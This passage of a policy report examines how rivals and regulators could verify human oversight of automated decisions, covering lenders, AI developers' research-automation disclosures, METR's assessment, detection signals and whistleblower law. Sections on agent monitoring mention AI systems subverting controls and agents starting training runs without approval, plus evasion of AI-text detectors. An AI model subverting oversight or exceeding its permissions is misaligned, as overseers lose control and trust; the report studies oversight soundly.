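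Qualified reviewers' paid time per refusal would be a better figure for lenders to disclose than the share of refusals a person approved. It comes to 12 minutes at A and 72 seconds at B. An outsider could check the hours against payroll and tax records, and the refusals against a sample of letters. The form would have to exclude managers and time spent on other work, or B would count both. A would then have a reason to publish its figure, and B would have to publish its own or let others notice that it hadn't.

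## What have AI developers disclosed about automating their own research?

In September 2026 two rival AI developers published figures on how far they had automated their own research, though no law required it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its figures on 6 September, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed less than two weeks later. Both use AI agents to write code, run experiments and analyse results. A decision about which model to train next matters far more than a loan refusal, so each company has good reason to want to know whether people or AI make such decisions at the other. But because they chose different measures, neither can tell from the other's figures which of them has kept people more involved.

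### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. The levels in between include assistance, collaboration and AL4, where AI "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. In the terms used earlier for lenders, people are roughly on the loop at AL4 and out of it at AL5.

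By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then researched how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

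Claude rated its own role, and the records may have pushed its ratings up. AI agents leave extensive logs, while a researcher who changes the plan over lunch may leave no record of it. Chan and colleagues point out that these logs can make agents' work easier to audit than a person's.

Checking the ratings would take fairly little work. If outside researchers rated 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's verdicts, and found that AI had led 26% of them, the true share would very probably lie between 22% and 30%. But the researchers would need Anthropic's internal records, which a rival will never get.

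Even perfect ratings would not show how closely people oversee automated work. A task counts as AL4 whether the person supervising it studies the results or, like lender B's officer, approves them at a glance.

### Who watches the agents

Anthropic's figures on overseeing agents mostly describe automated monitoring. One system checks actions before agents take them and can block or change them. IT之家 reports that this system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made in August 2026. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to people.

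That may be a sensible use of their time, but the blocking rate is hard to interpret, because agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous or the system may miss most of what they attempt. Planting dangerous actions, as Anthropic did in its experiment with users of Claude Code, would show how many the system catches.

The computing figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic warned that safety research's share of the total is a poor guide to the company's effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. The share also doesn't show who makes the decisions in either kind of research.

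### OpenAI's running time and interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly measures how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

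Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026), published in Fortune, nevertheless makes the much stronger claim that the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that people worked.

OpenAI's figures on human interventions bear more directly on who decides. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. The count doesn't distinguish a correction that saved the experiment from a brief instruction to carry on.

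OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). OpenAI says, "People still set our research priorities," and that people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

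The token count is weak evidence for that statement. An agent might need 200,000 tokens to write and debug a program but only 200 to recommend dropping a project, so its advice could settle many decisions while adding little to the total. In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements, which also covers how researchers divide their time and what they think of using AI. Time is a better measure than tokens here because it shows whether people still spend hours on planning.

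### Why nobody can rank the two companies

| Company | Measure | Result | Unit | Rater or source | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work that AI leads | About 26% | Share of research work | Claude | Tasks from July, reported for August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Blocked actions | About 0.002% | Agent decisions | Automatic monitor | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Computing use | Split between AI development and safety research | Share of computing power | Company data | 13–20 July 2026 |
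| OpenAI | Agent effort | 3.1 per human workday | Eight hours of running time | Usage data | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Human intervention | Over half | Successful tasks of four to eight human hours | AI classifier | January–July 2026 |
| OpenAI | High-level planning | Minimal | Share of agents' output tokens | Company analysis | January–August 2026 |

Two companies with identical research teams could truthfully report very different numbers, depending on which of these measures they use. Suppose each team does ten tasks in a week. In nine of them, a researcher closely steers an agent for an hour each. In the tenth, an agent works alone for 60 hours. One company could report that AI led 10% of its tasks, and the other that 87% of its agent-hours (60 of 69) went into work that AI led.

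Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this with existing methods. Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels and OpenAI used its list of activities. If both companies rated every activity on the list by level, with the same sampling rules and the same outside raters, a reader could see whether AI led 5% or 50% of the decisions about what to work on. An overall average would hide that share, because there are far more coding tasks than decisions about what to train.

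### Why the share of code says little

The most widely quoted automation figure is the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google. Yet Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the work while Claude writes the code.

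AI's share of the code can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a day by hand, then adds agents that write 9,000 lines of tests and small tools. AI writes 90% of the code, but the team writes as much as before and may still make every decision. Conversely, a researcher could write all the code for an experiment that an AI system had chosen, and AI's share would be zero.

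### Measures closer to oversight

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work that needs checking, while the company may employ fewer people who can check it. Those people may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors, since they no longer do the work themselves.

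The paper recommends that companies wanting to track this start by recording how AI is used in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems may do without permission. Time records would show whether researchers spend the hours agents save on checking the agents' work or on building more capable models. A list of permissions would immediately show a policy change, such as allowing agents to start large training runs without approval.

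Two further measures take more effort. A company could count the incidents in which AI systems subverted its controls. It could also re-examine AI-made work to count the defects that human reviewers missed, which would take the most effort but test oversight most directly. The measures are more useful together. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew while defects also increased.

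They suggest that governments confidentially collect four measures: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. Governments could then publish industry-wide totals. As with loan refusals, these totals would do little to conceal each company's figures if only a few companies reported.

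In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its assessment of the risks from automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff surveys are also one way to measure AI's part in high-stakes decisions, but they would probably have similar problems there, and staff might have more reason to slant their answers.

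### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate from inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

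METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 until then. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are.

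METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered this guess substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

Even a precise estimate of research speed would be little help to a rival trying to learn whether people still make the decisions, because research could go twice as fast while people made every important decision, or continue at its old pace after they had stopped making any.

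Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

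METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with both 1.2 and 1.97, and a rival might respond very differently to those two numbers.

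A company close to a threshold has a reason to word its disclosures vaguely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

### What reassures a rival may also help it

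According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential material that might speed up its competitors. The concern is reasonable, because METR had seen metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. A competitor could use this information to work out where extra computing power would help most, but would also need it to judge whether METR's estimate was right.

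Evidence of a rival's speed doesn't encourage restraint either. In the lenders' stag hunt, A automates once it sees that B has done so. If a developer reads that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, it may decide that it would fall behind if it kept slow human reviews. Redaction arguably adds to this pressure, because rivals learn the alarming conclusion but can't examine the evidence for reasons to doubt it.

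Evidence about human oversight could give away much less. A competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from a rule that no agent may start a large training run without two people's approval, or from the time those people spend on each approval. A narrow question would also expose less of a company's strategy than the staff survey that Chan and colleagues propose. A developer could, for instance, report how many training runs above an agreed size began without a person's approval, and leave out what the runs were for.

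### A common limit on models

Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to do. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has "shared safety bars". Pachocki wants auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the safety frameworks that companies now adopt voluntarily.

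A shared bar needs a quantity that every developer can measure in the same way. Pretraining loss is one candidate. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token a probability of pᵢ at position i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. At 1/6, the loss would be about 1.79. Models with lower loss are generally more capable, so developers could agree not to train any model below a certain loss. An auditor could measure a model's loss on a secret text without learning how the developer had trained it.

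The auditor would have to use the same text for every company and correct for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. The limit would also miss some progress, since reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

A model's loss also doesn't show how much humans oversaw its development. The loss could be 1.79 whether 200 researchers made the decisions or agents made them while one person watched. A limit on loss could even encourage automation by freeing computing power for other uses. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A developer that reached an agreed loss limit could likewise use its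 spare computing power to run more research agents.

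## Can a rival infer automation from outside?

A firm's dealings with outsiders can reveal something about its automation even if it discloses nothing. Suppose a mortgage broker sends applications to lenders A and B and tells A that B refused one after 40 seconds. A then knows that nobody at B spent 12 minutes on that file. Outside evidence needs no cooperation from B, but A has to guess B's internal process from its visible results.

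### Signs of automation

| Signal | Why it suggests automation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast replies | Nobody can study a file in seconds | The applicant failed a simple rule, such as a minimum age |
| Activity at night | Programs don't sleep | Night shifts, staff abroad or scheduled emails |
| High output per employee | Software does work that staff used to do | Contractors or easier cases |
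| Identical errors | A program repeats its mistake in every similar case, while people make different ones | A shared rulebook or faulty data |
| Writing style | Language models have recognisable habits | An officer made the decision and had AI write the letter |
| Job advertisements | A firm that automates may stop hiring loan officers and look for engineers | Few officers have left |
| Traces in public code | Some AI tools sign the code they write | A person directed and checked the work |

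A rival can learn more from reply times on busy days than from the average reply time. If A has to refuse 600 applications in a day instead of 400, its ten officers leave 200 people waiting until the next day, while a program could answer all 600 at its usual speed.

Output per employee can change a lot. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). A rival could estimate output per officer from B's lending volume and staff size, but the estimate wouldn't show how carefully the officers worked.

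### Petrol stations that changed their habits

German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the authorities in real time since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, worked it out from the prices. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the four habits they examined in an article with the same title:

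- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each station and habit, the researchers looked for the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a lasting change. Because a single change could have many causes, such as a new manager, they classed a station as using the software only if at least two habits changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

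Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading, which supports the method. But the researchers had no customer list to check individual stations against, and the count of adopters depends on which habits they chose. Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft used three habits and classed about 30% of stations as adopters.

Adopting the software raised profit margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. Stations in those areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. The public price data that revealed the software's use also let it track competitors' prices, so publishing lenders' terms in real time could have the same drawback.

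The prices indicate when the software arrived, but not whether a manager still checked its choices. Clark and Ershov report that the software developers said a large majority of users let it run without human intervention.

### Sellers and traders

Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, recorded prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They expected a pricing program to follow other sellers' prices, so they compared each seller's price with the lowest price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two prices always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

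The test classed a seller as algorithmic if the correlation was at least 0.7 and the seller had changed its price at least 20 times. It identified 543 sellers, or 2.4% of the total. Requiring only ten changes would have identified 918, and the researchers had no confirmed cases to show which count was more accurate. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) used a similar correlation with a cutoff of 0.3 and classed an average of 31.1% of sellers as algorithmic. It studied different sellers, but the lower cutoff probably explains part of the difference.

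The speed of price changes also misled Chen and colleagues at first. In a trial that checked five products every minute, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Many of these were probably old prices that reappeared briefly while Amazon's computers updated, rather than sellers' decisions.

Researchers who lack the order labels that futures exchanges collect can estimate algorithmic trading from message traffic. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, counted orders, cancellations and trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A person might send one order for $100,000 of shares, while a program might split it into 50 orders and repeatedly cancel and replace them. More messages for the same amount of trading suggest more algorithmic trading. This measure indicates how automated the trading in a share is, but it doesn't identify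 the firms responsible.

### What public code reveals about review

AI developers do much of their work in private, but many publish some of their code. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting) from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026.

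One study counted a pull request as AI-assisted if an AI tool had signed the code, a known AI agent had submitted it, or its branch had a name typical of AI tools. By this measure, 17% of pull requests were AI-assisted in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2025. This is a lower bound on AI use in the repositories studied, because some tools leave no trace and a common way of merging code erases the traces that others leave. The study left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole industry.

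In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.4 on AI-assisted pull requests and 1.8 on the others. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as before. The drop in comments suggests that people examined each line less closely, a change that a count of reviews would not show.

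Reviewers may be working as hard as before but falling behind. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. At 46% of the old comment rate, that code would receive about 1.3 times as many comments (2.83 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of pull requests, and the line counts include automatically generated files, which may need few comments.

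How much AI use an outsider finds depends on where they look. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had traces of coding agents in October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared pull requests with commits, which are saved changes to code. Searching pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed Claude Code, while searching commits missed nearly all the projects using OpenAI's Codex. If A monitored only commits, a rival that switched from Claude Code to Codex would seem to have stopped using AI.

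The totals are uncertain too. Khosravani and Mockus attributed over 320,000 commits a month to agents by April 2026, while The Next Web reported 2.6 million a week from Claude Code alone. The second rate is more than thirty times the first. Differences in coverage and dates may explain some of the gap, but a rival could draw very different conclusions from the two figures.

### Who wrote the letter?

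Software can now accurately identify text written entirely by AI, at least in English. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of such texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none.

Letters that mix human and AI work are harder to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, the best model in a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose 81% of the time. Even a correct classification could mislead A, because an officer may study an application carefully and then have AI write the letter.

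Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with the ideas, which is closer to asking who made the decision. Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time. But the texts averaged about 750 words and included essays, stories and peer reviews. A refusal letter that gives "insufficient income" as its only reason contains hardly any ideas to judge.

A dishonest firm can also disguise its use of AI in writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had AI polish 642 scientific abstracts. An earlier version of Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38% and 49%. Each detector flagged no more than about 4% of AI-edited and AI-written abstracts after a program designed to evade detection had rewritten them. If A's officers openly used AI to polish their letters and B disguised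 its AI-written letters, A would look more automated than B.

The choice of detector also matters. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open version of Pangram identified 94% of texts that people and AI had written together, but another detector, Binoculars, identified only 34%. Some detectors fail badly outside the language they were trained on. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-written.

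### How far one signal should change A's mind

Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B keeps human oversight. A telltale signal, such as refusals sent at 3 a.m., appears at 80% of automated lenders and 20% of the others. Out of 100 lenders like B, A would expect:

| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70 keep oversight | 14 | 56 |
| 30 have automated | 24 | 6 |

If A sees no signal, the chance that B keeps oversight is

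56 / (56 + 6) ≈ 90%.

If A sees the signal, the chance is 14 / (14 + 24), or about 37%. In the stag hunt described earlier, A keeps its officers only if this chance is above two-thirds, so it would keep them if it saw no signal and automate if it saw one.

Suppose automated lenders learn to hide the signal, so that it appears at only 30% of them. Nine of the 30 would show it and 21 would not. If A sees no signal, A's confidence rises only from 70% to 56 / (56 + 21), or about 73%.

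Hiding also makes the signal more harmful to honest lenders. Of the 23 lenders that now show the signal, 14 (about 61%) keep oversight. That is still below two-thirds, so A would automate even though B was probably keeping its promise.

The 80%, 20% and 30% in this example are assumptions. To measure them, A would need a group of lenders whose automation it already knew, and neither the petrol study nor the Amazon study had a comparable group.

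### Cheap and costly disguises

B could easily make its program wait several hours before sending a refusal and send nothing outside office hours. Once lenders knew that rivals watched reply times, a slow reply would be almost no evidence of oversight. B could fake job advertisements almost as easily, because it need not hire anyone who applies.

Faking a larger staff would cost B much more than faking a delay, because hiring nine more officers would use up everything it saves by automating. A could estimate the size of B's staff from its office space and its employees' public career profiles, and even a rough estimate would be better evidence than a delay.

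A firm also gives up more by disguising its automation when the disguise removes the benefit of automating. A petrol station or trading firm that slowed its program down would lose some of the advantage it bought the program for. B's program mainly saves wages, and it would save just as much if B sent its refusal letters the next morning. Reply times are therefore better evidence of automation in pricing and trading than in lending. B might not want to delay its approvals, since borrowers may choose the lender that answers first, but the promise covers only refusals.

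### Machine speed and missing judgement

A refusal after 40 seconds rules out a 12-minute review, but a refusal after two days doesn't show that one took place. B's officer may have approved the refusal at a glance and left the letter in a queue. That letter would look the same to the applicant as a letter from one of A's officers.

A can't learn much from the decisions themselves either. In the earlier example, a careful officer would reverse only eight of B's 400 refusals a day. The other 392 letters would be the same without the review, and A would need the applicants' files to find the eight. An outsider usually has only the refusal letter, whereas inspectors can at least examine a drone's wreckage.

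A rival can sometimes infer automation from an absurd decision. Chen and colleagues mention two pricing programs that drove the price of a used textbook on Amazon to $23 million. A person reviewing that price would surely have noticed the error, so it is good evidence that nobody was checking. But such errors are rare, and a firm can avoid them by putting simple limits on its program, without any human review.

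### The cost of a false accusation

If A automates because it wrongly suspects B of automating, B's payoff falls from 4 to 0 while B keeps its officers. B will probably then automate too, leaving each lender with 2 instead of 4. If each lender punishes a suspected breach by never cooperating again, one misleading signal could end the arrangement for good.

A public accusation can also damage someone's reputation. In May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a short story, and Granta, the literary magazine that had published it, asked Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was later cleared and won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, according to Desai and colleagues. A lender accused of automating its decisions could lose customers before it could show its records. But the accuser would often be a competitor that stood to gain those customers, so the public would have reason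 to doubt the accusation.

To avoid being suspected of automating its decisions, an honest lender such as A might also delay its refusals or stop its officers from using AI to improve their letters. Either change would make its service worse without adding any oversight.

A can reduce these costs by treating a signal as a reason to investigate, much as roadside inspectors use radio warnings to choose which trucks to stop. It could ask a regulator to sample B's log and payroll, and keep its own officers until the result arrives. If A is wrong, B loses some time to the inspection, but neither lender has given up its officers.

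## Would insiders report that human oversight had been removed?

Lender A has to guess from reply times and job advertisements how B makes its decisions, but some of B's staff know. The engineer who maintains the scoring program knows whether it sends out refusals that never enter the log. The loan officer knows whether a manager has said to approve whatever the program proposes. The nine people who filled the empty desks during an inspection know they returned to their usual jobs afterwards. An inspector may find no trace of this, since managers can give such instructions aloud.

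American regulators learned of the unread foreclosure affidavits largely by interviewing bank staff. Those employees only had to answer questions, which is easier than coming forward unprompted.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. A 2007 version of the paper credited employees with exposing 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%.

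Employees exposed more frauds than any of those other groups. People inside the companies must usually have known about the frauds, but about four-fifths still came out some other way. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often employees who know about a fraud report it.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In industries where employees could claim such a reward, they exposed about two in five of the frauds, at least twice their share elsewhere. The 2007 version of the study found no increase in frivolous suits. Those industries may differ in other ways, but research on similar state laws also supports the use of rewards. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually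 Deter Fraud?* reports evidence from companies exposed to such laws that rewards deter fraud, and Berger and Lee, two accounting scholars, found a stronger effect where the rewards were larger. Lender A needs deterrence most, because it would rather B kept its officers than got caught after removing them.

The SEC has its own award programme, which can pay an informant 10 to 30% of the money collected if a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It received about 25,000 tips in the year to that September, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. B's officer could seek an award only if B had broken securities law, for example by misleading its investors about human review, so a broken promise to a rival would not be enough by itself.

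Most informants get nothing, and many lose their jobs. Of the employees in the fraud study whose names became known, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" unless they can claim a reward.

### Whom the law protects

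California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the largest AI companies. The European Union's general whistleblower law is older and much broader. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add federal protection.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
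|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act | The employer, an authority or, under certain conditions, the public |
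| US bill | Employees and, in a later version, contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer or the government |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. An ordinary engineer who noticed that AI agents were starting training runs without approval would probably not be a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect a report of a violation. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

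Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act. Protection against retaliation for reporting them began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, runs a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to those providers. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office aims to say within 14 working days whether a case is within its powers, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

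A researcher in San Francisco could also use this channel, but might have no protection from dismissal. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, advises that the directive's safeguards apply to people whose contracts come under EU law. A loan officer at B, which only uses a scoring program, would normally report to a national authority instead.

The American bill is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Senators Grassley and Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed one version of that bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according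 to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### When removing oversight is legal

B's promise to A is not a law, so an employee who reveals that B has broken it may not be reporting a legal violation. In Europe, an officer could argue that refusals by the program alone breach Article 22 of the GDPR, and the whistleblower directive covers data protection breaches. After the SCHUFA ruling, the argument might also cover refusals that an officer approves in 72 seconds. But the AI Act's requirement that lenders assign competent overseers doesn't apply until December 2027.

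AI developers have even more freedom, because no general rule requires a person to decide which experiment to run or which model to train next. A company could hand those decisions to agents without breaking the law. An employee who reported the change would then have to show that it created a danger serious enough to qualify for whistleblower protection. SB 53 mentions conduct without "meaningful human oversight", but only where a model carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

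*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) presents this as the main reason to pass the federal bill, which would protect warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct. The bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger comes from the law for federal employees, and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe to meet it. The bill would help someone who saw agents running risky experiments unsupervised, but it would hardly help B's officer, because unread loan applications don't threaten public safety or national security.

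A developer can also make removing oversight illegal for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework stated that two people must approve every large training run, a covered employee could report a run that nobody had approved. The company could still drop the rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and rivals could read both. But a cautious company may leave such a precise commitment out of its framework.

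Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) defines breaches to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, even if that conduct is lawful. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, this could cover a lender that appoints a qualified overseer but allows 72 seconds per file. However, the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) reports that several member states left this part of the definition out of their national laws.

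### Agreements to stay silent

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from such promises.

That change left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism based on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids revealing internal information. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

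SB 53 now forbids developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. The EU directive goes further, because nobody can waive its protection and a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in a protected report if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to expose a breach.

Employers can still dismiss whistleblowers and give another reason. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes three former workers who say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a lawsuit with a similar allegation against xAI. Outsiders can't tell from the dismissals alone who is right, so the burden of proof matters. Under SB 53, once an employee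 shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the EU, courts must presume retaliation once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm.

### Fewer staff, fewer witnesses

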